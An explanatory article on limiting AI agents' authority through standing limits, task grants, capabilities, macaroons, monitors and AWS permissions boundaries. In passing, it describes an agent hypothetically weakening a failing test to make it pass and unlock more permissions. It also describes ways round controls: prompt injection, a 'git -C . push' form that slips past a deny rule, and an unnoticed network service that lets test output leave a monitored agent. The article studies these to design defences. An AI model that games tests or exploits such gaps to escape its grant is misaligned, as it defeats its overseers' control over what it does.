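# Standing constraints and task-specific grants of authority for AI agents

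## What standing limits and task grants are

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing and calling software tools. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a request for an action, such as reading a file or running a command. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which writes its next request. The loop ends when, for instance, the agent reaches the goal or needs an answer from a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, adds two more components, the tools themselves (email, a database, a payment system) and the environment, which determines what files and networks the agent can reach.

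An organisation that uses an AI agent usually gives it two sets of rules. Standing constraints, or standing limits, apply to every task until someone with the authority to change them does so. A task grant gives the agent authority for one task, under stated conditions.

Suppose a software company has a maintenance agent. The agent may never delete production data (the live data customers depend on), send customer data outside the company or spend over $200 a day. When some automated tests fail, an engineer assigns the agent a ticket, which is a written request for a single repair. For this ticket, the agent may edit two files, run the tests, restart a test server and spend up to $50, until the tests pass or two hours are up.

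The company needs both sets because its standing limits do not specify which files the agent should repair, and an engineer writing a ticket in a hurry will not restate the company's policy on customer data.

### Principals, permissions and authority

The company and the engineer are the agent's principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf it acts. Anthropic uses the word in its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to mean those whose instructions Claude should give weight to. It distinguishes them from third parties, whose interests count but who give no orders. A customer whose records are in the company's database is a third party. Writers on computer security often use "principal" more broadly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), for example, counts agents and services as principals too. The narrower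 sense is more useful for asking who may set or change a rule.

A permission is a rule that allows one kind of operation on one kind of resource, such as editing a certain file. Authority is everything the agent can bring about through its permissions and credentials, and it can be much broader than the list of permissions suggests. Suppose one of the two files in the ticket is a test script. The agent may edit and run the script, so it can run any code with whatever access the test machine has. If that machine stores a password for the production database, the agent has the authority to delete production data, although no permission on its list mentions the database. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) summarizes the distinction as "Permissions name interfaces; authority describes consequences", and argues that consequences are what a principal wants to limit.

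Zhou and Zhang define a task grant as a delegation of part of the user's authority to an agent, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Having a tool available does not by itself give an agent permission to use it. If the fault turns out to lie in a third file, the maintenance agent needs an approval before it edits that file, even though its editing tool can open it.

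Wei and Xiong give the grant a formal structure. It records who issued it, to which agent, for which task, what effects it allows, what must happen before certain effects, which sources may fill in open details, and its time and spending limits. The engineer's ticket covers most of this but doesn't specify whether the agent may take the test server's name from a page on the company wiki. Gaps like this are easy to leave and exploit.

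A standing limit can still be changed by someone with the authority to do so. The company's finance director may raise the $200 limit, but the engineer who writes the ticket may not. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses its published rules for how its models should behave, makes a related distinction between hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, and defaults, which apply until one of them asks for something else. A default also applies to every task, but it does not limit what the person giving the task can authorize, because that person can override it.

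### Three places where a limit can live

A rule such as "never delete production data" can be trained into the model, written in instructions that the model reads, or enforced by access checks outside the model. Even with the same wording, the rule's force depends on which method is used.

Developers train some limits into the model. Anthropic's constitution names a few hard constraints, things Claude should never do whatever the instructions or arguments, and leaves most other conduct to judgment. Anthropic explains that bright lines make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. Trained behaviour has the advantage of covering a broad range of situations. A model trained to be careful with data may stop at a harmless-looking script after reading that it empties a table, while a rule written for delete commands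 would have let the script run.

Training does not guarantee that an agent will keep to a limit, however. OpenAI points out that training cannot cover every situation that arises in use, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that models are probabilistic, so training influences what an agent tends to do but does not restrict what it is able to do. It also reports success rates for prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text that poses as an instruction. Against Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, but the rate rose to around 5 or 6% when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went. Both rates are low, but the higher one seems more relevant to a limit that contains the word "never" on an agent that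 reads text from strangers. In addition, the maintenance company's supplier trains the model for all customers at once and will not train in one customer's $200 limit.

Written instructions can fill that gap. The company can put its three limits into the text that the model receives at the start of every task, and can change them quickly. It can also use terms such as "customer data", which a language model can interpret even though no file system defines them. But the instructions depend entirely on the model's trained tendency to follow them. Anthropic states in its documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, that instructions in a prompt shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what the program allows.

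The instructions also share the model's context, the text it works from, with everything else the agent reads. Wei and Xiong describe that context as one "that the Internet can write into". In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send a report to an approved contact, and a trusted directory lists that contact as Alice. A retrieved document then contains a request to copy in Bob as well. The directory fills in a detail of what the user has already decided, while the request would add a new disclosure that no principal has authorised. The model can be instructed to treat the two differently, but nothing in the context forces it to.

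Access checks work outside the model. They include permission rules in the harness, sandboxes (closed environments with restricted files and network connections) and withheld credentials. Claude Code, for instance, lets users write rules that allow a tool, deny it or require approval first, and the program applies them whatever the model has concluded. Anthropic observes that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can extract them from it, whether the risk comes from a careless user, an attacker or a model that has found an unexpected path to its goal.

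The strictest form of access check is a reference monitor, a component that checks every protected action before it takes effect. Irvine traces the concept to the 1972 Anderson Report on computer security. The US government's catalogue of security controls still includes it. The catalogue entry, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires the monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

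Wei and Xiong prove that, under two assumptions, such a check prevents every effect that a grant does not allow. Let C be the set of effects the grant allows and, for each tool call c, let κ(c) be a list of the effects the call could have. The check allows the call only if κ(c) ⊆ C, meaning that every listed effect is allowed. The assumptions are that the lists are complete and that no effect bypasses the check. Any effect that occurs is then on the list of a call that passed, so it belongs to C. The proof is two lines long because the difficulty is in meeting the assumptions. Wei and Xiong call completeness the hard one, and they have not yet measured a deployed system built this way.

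In ordinary use, a rule can miss another form of the command it blocks or another route to the same files. A Claude Code rule that refuses commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository, does not match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule on command text covers the form the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program. The University of Vermont notes in its Claude Code guidance that the agent can reach files through its built-in file tools or through shell commands, and that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other.

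Restrictions can also be lost when one system passes a permission to another, even if each system works correctly. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the user permits the agent to send one summary to Alice, but the software issues the agent a credential that records only permission to send mail. The mail service accepts the credential and would also deliver to Bob. The checks are also software and can have faults. Anthropic found that long-established isolation tools held up in its products, while custom-built components were the weak point.

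This suggests enforcing each of the maintenance agent's limits in a different place. The company can protect production data by keeping the production password off every machine the agent can reach. It can enforce the $200 limit at the payment account, with a running total that covers all tickets. Customer data is harder to protect, because a check would have to recognise it inside an error message or a paraphrase. Blocking most outgoing connections removes much of the danger, but the company has to rely on instructions and training for the connections that remain.

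### Least privilege, denial by default and complete checking

Engineers judge access checks by standards that are older than AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, three of which apply directly to standing limits and task grants.

Least privilege requires every program and user to work with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

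Under denial by default, which Saltzer and Schroeder call "fail-safe defaults", a system refuses access unless someone has justified an exception. This makes mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks legitimate work, and a user complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, and in normal use nobody may notice. The maintenance agent's standing limits are prohibitions, so they have this weakness. Its task grant is a list of permissions, and under denial by default it already excludes whatever it does not mention. The standing limits matter when the grant permits too much, or when a permitted step has an effect that whoever wrote the grant did not foresee.

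Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. The system must reliably identify where each request comes from, and designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. If the engineer cancels the ticket after an hour, a harness that still relies on a check made in the first minute will let the agent continue.

Practitioners have followed these principles unevenly. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) wrote that least privilege had become a staple of security work, whereas complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Even least privilege is accepted more widely than it is practiced. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2004) observed in *The Structure of Authority* that programmers commonly grant excess authority to get things working.

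Agent software shows the same pattern. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents over the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. About 41% of them exposed their tools without authentication. Denial by default also has exceptions. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, according to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation. Administrators who need the sandbox as a security barrier can make the program stop instead.

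### Why agents strain these principles

Applying least privilege requires knowing what the job needs. Zhou and Zhang argue that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the principal hands over authority, because the agent discovers resources and changes tools as results come in. The engineer guesses where the fault lies and names two files. If the grant covers only those two, the agent may be blocked when it needs a third. A broader grant gives it access to files it never needed.

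The permissions a task needs also depend on which plan the agent picks. Zhou and Zhang write G for the permissions in the grant and A(π) for those that a plan π requires, and propose that the agent look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G. Suppose the maintenance agent could find the fault either by reading the error log on the test machine or by paying an outside analysis service $30 to examine the log. Granting only the permissions needed to use the outside service would satisfy least privilege for that plan, but it would still grant more than the ticket requires, because the agent could read the log itself without sending anything to anyone.

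Complete mediation is harder to achieve because one call can set off effects in several systems. Wei and Xiong add that a tool's behaviour can change while its name and inputs stay the same, so a check that was adequate last month may now miss something. People have always improvised their requests too, but Wei and Xiong argue that older systems assumed a person was present in every session. An agent may issue hundreds of requests that no person reads, some of them prompted by text from outside the company.

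The engineer cannot foresee every step the ticket will lead to, and neither could the people who wrote the company's standing limits. Suppose the error log contains customer records. The ticket allows the agent to spend $50, which covers the analysis service, but using the service would send customer data outside the company. Or suppose other tickets have used up the day's $200 by noon, while this grant still allows $50 and its two hours have not run out. The company needs a way to decide whether the grant or the standing limits apply when they conflict.

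## Capability-based security and the passing on of authority

The maintenance agent has credentials from the company that last from ticket to ticket, and a grant from the engineer for one repair. Ordinary programs also got their authority from two sources long before AI agents existed, and this caused a fault that capability-based security is meant to remove. In this approach, a program gains access to a resource by holding a capability, an unforgeable token that both names the resource and carries the right to use it.

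### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a nearly true incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, was stored in a directory called SYSX. To collect statistics on how customers used the programming language, Tymshare gave the compiler a standing right to write files in SYSX, where the statistics file was. SYSX also contained the billing records, in a file called BILL.

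Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and supplied it. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The obvious fixes do not work well. The compiler cannot block all output to SYSX, because someone with legitimate access to the directory might want output there. A list of sensitive file names would need updating whenever anyone added a file. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler was supposed to use the company's authority to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a "switch hats" command that let a program choose between the two.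 However, some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and the command covered only authority over files.

The maintenance agent could make the same mistake. Suppose its account can write anywhere in a shared folder because it saves test reports there, and the folder also holds a list of invoices. A customer's bug report asks the agent to write its debugging output to a file and gives the name of the invoice list. The agent's account has permission to overwrite that file, so the customer only needs to know its name.

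### Ambient authority

The operating system at Tymshare did not require the compiler to specify which right it was using. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. In most file systems, for example, a program gives a file name, and the system checks whether the program's account may open that file.

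Requiring the program to present a key helps because the compiler could then use the company's key for statistics and the customer's key for debugging output. But it doesn't help if the program tries all its keys until one works, or if an agent's harness attaches whichever stored credential fits the request.

Capabilities remove this possibility by combining a file's name with the right to use it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer gives it one for the output file. A customer with no right to BILL has no such capability to give, and the compiler can't open the file from its name alone.

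This does not stop a program from picking the wrong token among the ones it properly holds. A compiler's code fixes which token goes with which output, but a language model chooses by interpreting text, which can mislead it. If the maintenance agent holds one token for the test server and another for a demonstration server that customers use, a misleading comment in a script could still lead it to restart the wrong one. Capabilities limit the damage to what the agent's tokens allow, so it matters which tokens it gets.

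### How authority spreads and how it ends

In an object-capability system, programs and resources are objects that send each other messages. An object can obtain a capability in only four ways. It may have the capability when the system starts. It may create a new object and so hold the first capability to that object. Its creator may give it capabilities when creating it, or another object may send it one later.

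Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if she already holds capabilities to both of them. As Miller and colleagues point out, no transfer can then connect two objects that no path already joined. An administrator can use this to find the outer limit of an agent's authority. For example, if no path leads from the agent to the production database, no series of messages can create one.

A holder can also pass on less than it has, which is called attenuation. Watson, Anderson and colleagues, in *Capsicum* (2010), built this into a capability system for FreeBSD, a Unix operating system. A program makes a new capability from an old one by listing the rights the new one should carry. The kernel, the core of the operating system, refuses the request unless those rights are a subset of the old ones. If R₀ is the rights in the original grant and every holder passes on a subset of its own rights, then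 the nth holder's rights, Rₙ, satisfy Rₙ ⊆ R₀.

Miller and colleagues accept the long-standing criticism that a program cannot literally take back a capability once another program has it. They reply that the first program can still end the other's access through an intermediary, a method Redell described in 1974. Suppose the maintenance agent wants to give a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of its work, temporary access to the error log. It creates two linked objects, a forwarder and a switch. The sub-agent receives the forwarder, which passes its requests to the log only while the switch is on. When the maintenance agent turns the switch off, the sub-agent still has its capability but can no longer use it to reach the log. Anyone to whom the sub-agent passed the forwarder loses access too. The method does not recover what the sub-agent has already read or stop an action already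 under way.

### A macaroon for the maintenance agent

Object capabilities need an operating system or programming language that keeps programs from forging them. Separate web services do not share such a system. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) presents a token for this setting that uses cryptography to prevent forgery. Any holder of a macaroon can add restrictions, called caveats, but cannot remove any.

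The construction uses a message authentication code, or MAC, a function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short value. Without the key, nobody can compute the value for a new text, and the value does not reveal the key. Suppose the company's file service has a secret key K and issues a macaroon for ticket 417. It computes:

- s₀ = MAC(K, "ticket 417")
- s₁ = MAC(s₀, "file is parser.py or test_parser.py")
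- s₂ = MAC(s₁, "time is before 16:00")

Each result becomes the key for the next line. The maintenance agent receives the ticket number, the two caveats in plain text and the final value, s₂, but not K, s₀ or s₁.

The agent now wants a sub-agent to look for the fault in one file. Without contacting the file service, it adds three caveats:

- s₃ = MAC(s₂, "file is parser.py")
- s₄ = MAC(s₃, "operation is read")
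- s₅ = MAC(s₄, "time is before 14:30")

The agent gives the sub-agent the ticket number, all five caveats and s₅, and keeps s₂ to itself. When the sub-agent makes a request, the file service recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s₅. It then checks the request against every caveat.

If the sub-agent deletes the caveat "operation is read" so that it can edit the file, it needs a new final value that matches the shorter list. Computing that value requires s₃, which the sub-agent cannot work out from s₅. Adding "time is before 18:00" would not help either, because all the caveats must hold at once. The sub-agent can, however, narrow the token further for a third agent, using s₅ as the next key.

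A caveat can also require proof from another service. The maintenance agent might require the company's ticket system to confirm that ticket 417 is still open. The agent puts a fresh key in the caveat, encrypted once for the ticket system and once for the file service. The sub-agent sends the caveat to the ticket system, which returns a second macaroon made with the fresh key and valid for, say, one minute. The file service decrypts its own copy of the key and uses it to check the second macaroon. If the engineer closes the ticket, the ticket system stops issuing these macaroons, and the sub-agent loses access within a minute.

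Macaroons have several drawbacks. Anyone who copies one can use it within its caveats. Only the service that issued it can check it, because checking requires K. The narrowing also depends on the agent keeping s₂ secret, so a harness that lets the sub-agent read the agent's full context could undo the narrowing. To enforce a $50 spending limit, the payment service must keep its own running total, because checking each payment separately against the caveat would allow ten payments of $20. Madden (2024) adds that macaroons have no standard, and that the library most people treat as one is quirky and not widely liked.

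### Confinement

Another old objection is that capability systems cannot stop authority from spreading. Miller and colleagues trace its influence to a 1984 argument by Boebert. In his example, a computer has a secret level and a public level. Programs at the secret level may read public files but may not write to them, since they could leak secrets that way. A public program has a capability to write to a public file and stores a copy of the capability in that file. A secret program then reads the file, picks up the capability and uses it to write secrets into the file.

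Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if capabilities can be passed wherever data can. Most capability systems separate the two, so the right to read data from a file does not include the right to take capabilities from it. In such a system, the secret program can read the public file but gets no capability from it.

This reply does not apply to macaroons, which are strings of data. An agent that can send text to another agent can send it a macaroon, and an attacker can obtain an agent's token by persuading the agent to print it. Miller and colleagues note that designers have found ways around the problem for some systems whose capabilities are bit strings. For AI agents, a simple precaution is to keep the tokens in the harness and let the model refer to them by labels that are useless outside it. The harness then controls which agents may receive which tokens, much as a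 kernel would.

The seL4 kernel provides the strongest evidence that software can enforce capability rules. Its developers produced machine-checked proofs that the kernel's code matches its specification and that a program running on it can change only what its capabilities permit. Further proofs cover information leaks between programs, except leaks through timing. All these proofs assume that the hardware works correctly and that whoever sets up the system distributes the first capabilities properly. They do not establish whether a program should have a given capability, so if the engineer gives the maintenance agent a capability to delete production data, a correct kernel will let the agent delete it.

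### The effort of using capabilities

Capabilities also have a reputation for being impractical. Watson and colleagues tested this objection, which *Capability Myths Demolished* does not address, by adapting existing programs to Capsicum. In Capsicum, a program can enter a restricted mode that it cannot leave, where it can use only the resources for which it holds capabilities.

The largest example from Capsicum's designers was Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based. Chromium already handled risky web content in separate processes, and confining those processes with Capsicum took about 100 lines of code. The designers acknowledge that 100 lines would not have been enough without this existing division. On Windows, Chromium's developers had needed 22,350 lines for the same purpose, and still left network connections and some USB drives unprotected. Four other methods, on Linux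 and Mac OS X, took between 200 and 11,301 lines. These figures come from Capsicum's designers and measure programming effort more than security.

The designers added two lines to tcpdump, a smaller program that displays network traffic, to put it into the restricted mode. They then found that it could still read what the user typed at the terminal. It also could no longer look up internet addresses, because it opened the necessary files only after the restrictions had begun. To fix both problems, they had to find out what the program used and when. This is harder for an AI agent, which may use different resources each time it does the same task.

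Hardy thought such mixtures were a mistake. He argued that capabilities must be the foundation of a system, and that adding them to traditional access controls sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. He also reported that the capability systems he worked on were usually smaller than comparable conventional ones. But the companies that deploy AI agents already have accounts, passwords and permission lists, so Capsicum's gradual approach is probably more relevant.

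### Chains of agents

When one agent hands work to another, it has to decide how much authority to pass on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends attenuating authority at every step, so that a sub-agent can access only the resources its part of the task requires. The paper suggests using tokens based on macaroons or a similar design called Biscuits. One such token might give read-only access to a single project folder in Google Drive. The paper notes that the Model Context Protocol has no built-in way to narrow access like this, since a caller gets full use of a tool or none.

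They also propose "meta-permissions", which control the rights an agent may grant to others. For example, an agent may be good at using a database but bad at judging which other agents should use it. It could then keep its own access but need an outside verifier's approval before sharing it. If monitoring detects suspicious behaviour by an agent, the system should cancel its tokens along the whole chain.

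Attenuation does not prevent misunderstandings. The engineer asks for a repair, the maintenance agent asks a sub-agent to clean up the test data, and that agent asks another to empty a table. Each request may fall within the authority passed on, yet the last may be something the engineer never wanted. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents which comply with anything short of a clear violation will pass such errors down the chain. They want agents to notice when a request that looks safe is ambiguous in its context, and then to challenge it or ask a person to verify it. Long chains also make it hard to establish who is accountable for the result, so Tomašev and colleagues propose liability firebreaks, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything done further down or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. An agent has no money to pay damages, so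 in practice the first option requires a company that will pay. Tomašev and colleagues present these ideas as a framework and report no tests of it.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, have built and tested a different approach, relational authorization. Instead of giving each agent a token, their system keeps a central graph of who has delegated to whom, and consults it at every request. For a resource o, let H(o) be the people who may view it, D(o) the agents that a chain of delegations connects to one of those people, and S(o) the agents with an active session in the part of the organisation to which o belongs. The set allowed to view o is then

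H(o) ∪ (D(o) ∩ S(o)).

Ibrahim and Li prove that their system never allows an agent access unless it has both a chain of delegation from a permitted person and a session in the right place. If an engineer loses access to a folder, every agent that relied on the engineer's access loses it at the next check. Removing one delegation has the same effect on every agent below it, unless another valid chain remains.

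The proof does not establish that the person delegated the particular operation. If the engineer may both read and edit a folder, a chain and a session satisfy the theorem for either operation. A read-only delegation needs an extra condition, and Ibrahim and Li leave each organisation to define what counts as a narrower grant. The guarantee also holds only if every request goes through the check and the graph is accurate.

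Speed does not appear to be a serious obstacle. Ibrahim and Li tested the system on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. With about 786,000 recorded relations, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, about 1.3 times as long as without the agent layer. The mean more than doubled, because a minority of checks were much slower. The central graph makes authority easy to withdraw, but every request depends on reaching it, whereas an agent can narrow a macaroon without contacting anyone.

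### Why a prohibition needs a separate layer

Both approaches suit the engineer's ticket, which lists what the agent may do and until when. The rule "Never delete production data" is harder to express. In a pure capability system, the company would enforce it by ensuring that no capability to delete the data could ever reach the agent. Miller and colleagues would probably consider this enough, since they criticise researchers for adding further access checks to capability systems to fix problems that did not exist.

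Their argument is convincing when one designer controls which capabilities exist and where they can go. In a company, many people and services issue tokens, and they issue new ones for each ticket. An agent with several tokens can do whatever any one of them allows. If one macaroon has a caveat against deletion and another for the same database does not, the agent can use the second. The prohibition then holds only if every issuer includes it in every token.

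The answer to Boebert similarly depends on more than the capabilities themselves. In the example, an "oracle" has a record of the security level of every program and file, and issues only capabilities that respect the rule against leaks. Each capability is just a right to read or write something. The oracle and the controls on where capabilities can travel enforce the rule.

Relational authorization does not solve the problem by itself either. It limits the agent to what some person may do, but the engineer might have the right to delete production data in an emergency. A chain from the engineer could then give the agent that right, even though the company wants no agent to have it. Several tickets can also together exceed the company's daily spending limit even if every token is correct.

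Watson and colleagues consider rules set by a system's administrators a valuable part of its security policy, although they find such rules inadequate for dividing one program into parts with different rights. For the maintenance agent, such a rule could make the production database refuse every deletion requested by an agent, even one that a valid token would allow. The company could instead use a macaroon caveat that requires confirmation from a policy service, but the database would have to reject any macaroon without that caveat. Otherwise an agent could use such a macaroon to get around the prohibition.

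## Combining the two: a fixed ceiling over every grant

If the company keeps its prohibitions in one layer and issues tickets in another, its software needs a rule to determine the agent's effective authority, which is what the agent may do at a given moment. Let L be the set of effects that the standing limits do not prohibit, and G the set that a ticket grants. The software can permit everything in either set (L ∪ G), only what the ticket grants (G), or only what is in both sets (L ∩ G).

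Suppose the engineer's ticket names two files and also, because the engineer has forgotten the company's rule, lets the agent delete old records from the production database. The results differ:

| Rule | Edit the two named files | Edit a third file | Delete production records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add (L ∪ G) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replace (G) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cut down (L ∩ G) | Yes | No | No |

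Adding the ticket's permissions to the standing ones lets the agent edit a third file because no standing limit forbids it, so the ticket's list of files has no effect. Replacing the standing limits with the ticket keeps the agent to its two files, but lets one careless line in a ticket cancel a rule that the engineer has no right to change. Only the intersection, which allows what both permit, keeps the agent within the ticket and the standing limits.

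Two grants can usefully be combined by adding one to the other or by replacing one with the other. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, does both. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, a user within one account can generally open a resource if either the user's own policy or the resource's policy allows it, so the owner of a file can share it without editing anyone's account. AWS replaces one grant with another when a user switches to a role, which is a named set of permissions. AWS's *Switch from a user to an IAM role (console)* explains that the user gives up their ordinary permissions until they leave the role. Someone working in a test role therefore can't damage production with permissions left over from their usual job. But if any grant could add to or replace a standing limit, the limit would only be a default.

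### A ceiling that nothing in the task can raise

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) applies the intersection throughout a task, because the authority a task needs can change while the agent works. If someone replaces a local test program with one that reports to a remote service, running the tests requires network access. When the agent moves from editing code to publishing it, it needs a new kind of permission even though neither the agent nor its tools have changed.

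In their model, a grant fixes a ceiling B, which is a set of effects, and an initial active authority P₀ ⊆ B. It also lists the changes to the agent that the grant can survive. At each later time t, the software running the agent proposes a set of effects, Qₜ, and a monitor outside the agent's control computes the active authority:

Pₜ = Qₜ ∩ B.

A proposal that only shrinks the active authority is always accepted. Any other proposal, including one that swaps some effects for others, must meet an evidence condition written into the grant. Only a new grant from the user can replace B.

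For the maintenance agent, the ticket system could compute B as L ∩ G when the engineer files the ticket. The agent might start with permission to read the error log and run the tests. After the agent reproduces the fault, the harness proposes adding permission to edit parser.py, which the ticket names, and config.py, which the ticket doesn't name. The evidence condition is met, but editing config.py is outside B, so the monitor adds only the permission to edit parser.py.

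The theorem about this rule distinguishes what an action requests from what it does. Req(a) is the set of effects that the monitor has verified action a to request. Eff(Sₜ, a) is the set of effects the action actually produces in state Sₜ, which covers the agent, its tools and the current phase of the task. The monitor admits an action only if Req(a) ⊆ Pₜ. Zhang and Zhang's non-amplification theorem states that every protected effect then belongs to at least one ceiling that the user issued. It has four assumptions:

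- Protected effects occur only through actions that the monitor has admitted.
- Eff(Sₜ, a) ⊆ Req(a) for every admitted action, so an action never does more than the monitor thinks it will.
- All active authority, including any that the agent delegates, lies within a ceiling the user issued.
- The agent cannot alter the monitor.

The proof is a chain of inclusions:

Eff(Sₜ, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B.

The first inclusion follows from the second assumption, the next from the monitor's admission rule, and the last from the intersection with B. The chain covers every protected effect because each one passes through the monitor.

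Wei and Xiong's proof has nearly the same form, but it uses one fixed set of allowed effects. Here the active set can grow and shrink during the task, and the bound holds whatever evidence the agent offers for enlarging the set. This matters because agents can often produce the evidence themselves. The maintenance agent is allowed to edit test_parser.py, so it can make a failing test pass by weakening the test. If a passing test unlocks permission to restart the test server, the agent can unlock that permission at any time, but it still can't get anything outside B.

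A small Pₜ therefore gives little protection against a misbehaving agent if the agent can earn the rest of B by itself. To guarantee a tighter bound, Zhang and Zhang require at least one condition that the agent cannot bring about, such as a person's countersignature or a test run by an independent evaluator. They criticise schemes that give agents more autonomy as their record improves and eventually remove the last limit. If an agent can produce the record that moves it up, the scheme's guarantee is no stronger on the first day than at the highest stage.

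The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which an agent may run local tests but not use the network. The harness loads a new configuration that includes a network service and does not notify the monitor. The agent then runs the tests in a way that sends their output to that service. The monitor applies its rule correctly but to an outdated list of the agent's tools, so it treats the request as a local test and allows it. The agent can repeat this without limit.

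When the user has issued several grants, one action could draw on two tickets at once and do something that neither engineer intended. In the detailed version of the model, the monitor must therefore justify each action under a single grant.

Even with every assumption met, the theorem limits only which effects can occur. The agent could delete every line of parser.py without leaving B. The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent is still the one the user meant to authorise, or that information cannot leak through a combination of permitted effects. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing B. If B is too high, the guarantee is weak, and if it is too low, the agent must stop repeatedly. They have not yet measured how often either problem occurs.

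### Permissions boundaries in Amazon's cloud

AWS customers already use a ceiling of this kind, called a permissions boundary. An administrator attaches it to a user or role to set the most that its own policies can ever allow. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user called Shirley has a boundary that covers storage, monitoring and virtual servers, but her only permission is to create user accounts. Nothing falls within both, so she can't do anything. She can't create accounts because the boundary doesn't include account management, and she can't use the services it does include because a boundary grants nothing by itself.

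Boundaries can also limit the permissions people give to others. In another of AWS's examples, an administrator lets a colleague create accounts for new employees, as long as each account has the company's standard boundary, which the colleague cannot edit or remove. When he forgets to attach the boundary, AWS rejects the request. He then attaches it and gives the new employee, Nikhil, a policy with full control over account management. Nikhil can change his own password but cannot create users, because the boundary does not allow it.

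This differs from attenuation, in which nobody can pass on more authority than they hold. The colleague has no access to the company's storage, yet he can create a user who has it. AWS points out that the administrator is therefore effectively trusting him with the storage. An agent that is allowed to create accounts or roles likewise needs a boundary on itself and another on whatever it creates.

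AWS has a version of this for outside suppliers that need brief access to a customer's account. According to AWS's *Understanding permissions*, the supplier's temporary session can have fewer permissions than the customer's user, but never more. If the supplier creates a lasting role during the session, a separate boundary limits that role. For example, a supplier of data-processing software could use its session to set up servers, storage and a role. The role could later start and stop the servers, read the input data and write the results, but could not create anything new. Without the boundary, a brief grant to create a role could leave behind a role with much broader permissions. The supplier can't change the boundary once AWS has registered it. To replace it, the supplier has to register a new one and send the customer a new request, much as replacing B in Zhang and Zhang's model requires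 a new grant.

A resource's own policy can sometimes grant access that an AWS boundary never allowed. AWS distinguishes an implicit denial, where no policy allows an action, from an explicit one, where a policy forbids it by name. According to AWS (2025), its software first searches all the applicable policies for an explicit denial, and a single one is final. An implicit denial in a boundary doesn't always block access. For example, Nikhil's boundary explicitly denies access to a store of logs, but neither allows nor denies the service that holds the company's passwords. If the owners of the logs and of a password each give Nikhil access through the resource's own policy, he can read the password but not the logs.

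The gap can affect an AI agent on AWS that works in a temporary session of a role. An implicit denial in the boundary still applies if a resource's policy grants access to the role, but not if the policy grants access to the session itself. The maintenance company would do best to write "never delete production data" as an explicit denial and use a boundary for anything it hasn't thought of. It could put the denial in an organisation-wide policy, which limits every user and role in an account, so that an engineer who can edit the agent's role can't remove the denial.

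### One budget, several spenders

The intersection rule treats an effect as either allowed or not allowed, which works for files but not for money. Wei and Xiong observe that "two agents each permitted one purchase will buy two". If the maintenance agent splits its ticket between two sub-agents with a limit of $50 each, together they can spend $100, even though the delegation looks properly narrowed because neither limit exceeds the ticket's.

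A shared balance does not solve this by itself. If both sub-agents look up the balance at the same moment, both find $50 and both pay. The system has to check the balance and set the money aside in one indivisible step, which Wei and Xiong call an atomic reservation. Let β be the budget, r the amount reserved and s the amount spent. The ledger accepts a reservation only if afterwards

r + s ≤ β.

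If one sub-agent reserves $30, the other's request for $30 fails because the total of $60 would exceed β. When the first payment goes through, the ledger moves its $30 from r to s, and their sum stays the same. The inequality holds at the start and every step preserves it, so spending can never exceed β. The proof also requires the ledger to count each payment once. If an agent retries a payment that timed out, both attempts must carry the same identifying key. The ledger treats a payment with an unknown outcome as spent until someone confirms what happened.

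The reservation must cover the final cost, which is difficult when the price depends on the length of a model's answer. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, reserves the maximum use before it sends a request and settles the actual use later. If it can't tell what happened, it charges the maximum. It also charges each operation to every agent above the one that acted, so a sub-agent's use counts against its parent's budget. However, if the accounting fails, the system cannot undo a request that has already taken effect outside it.

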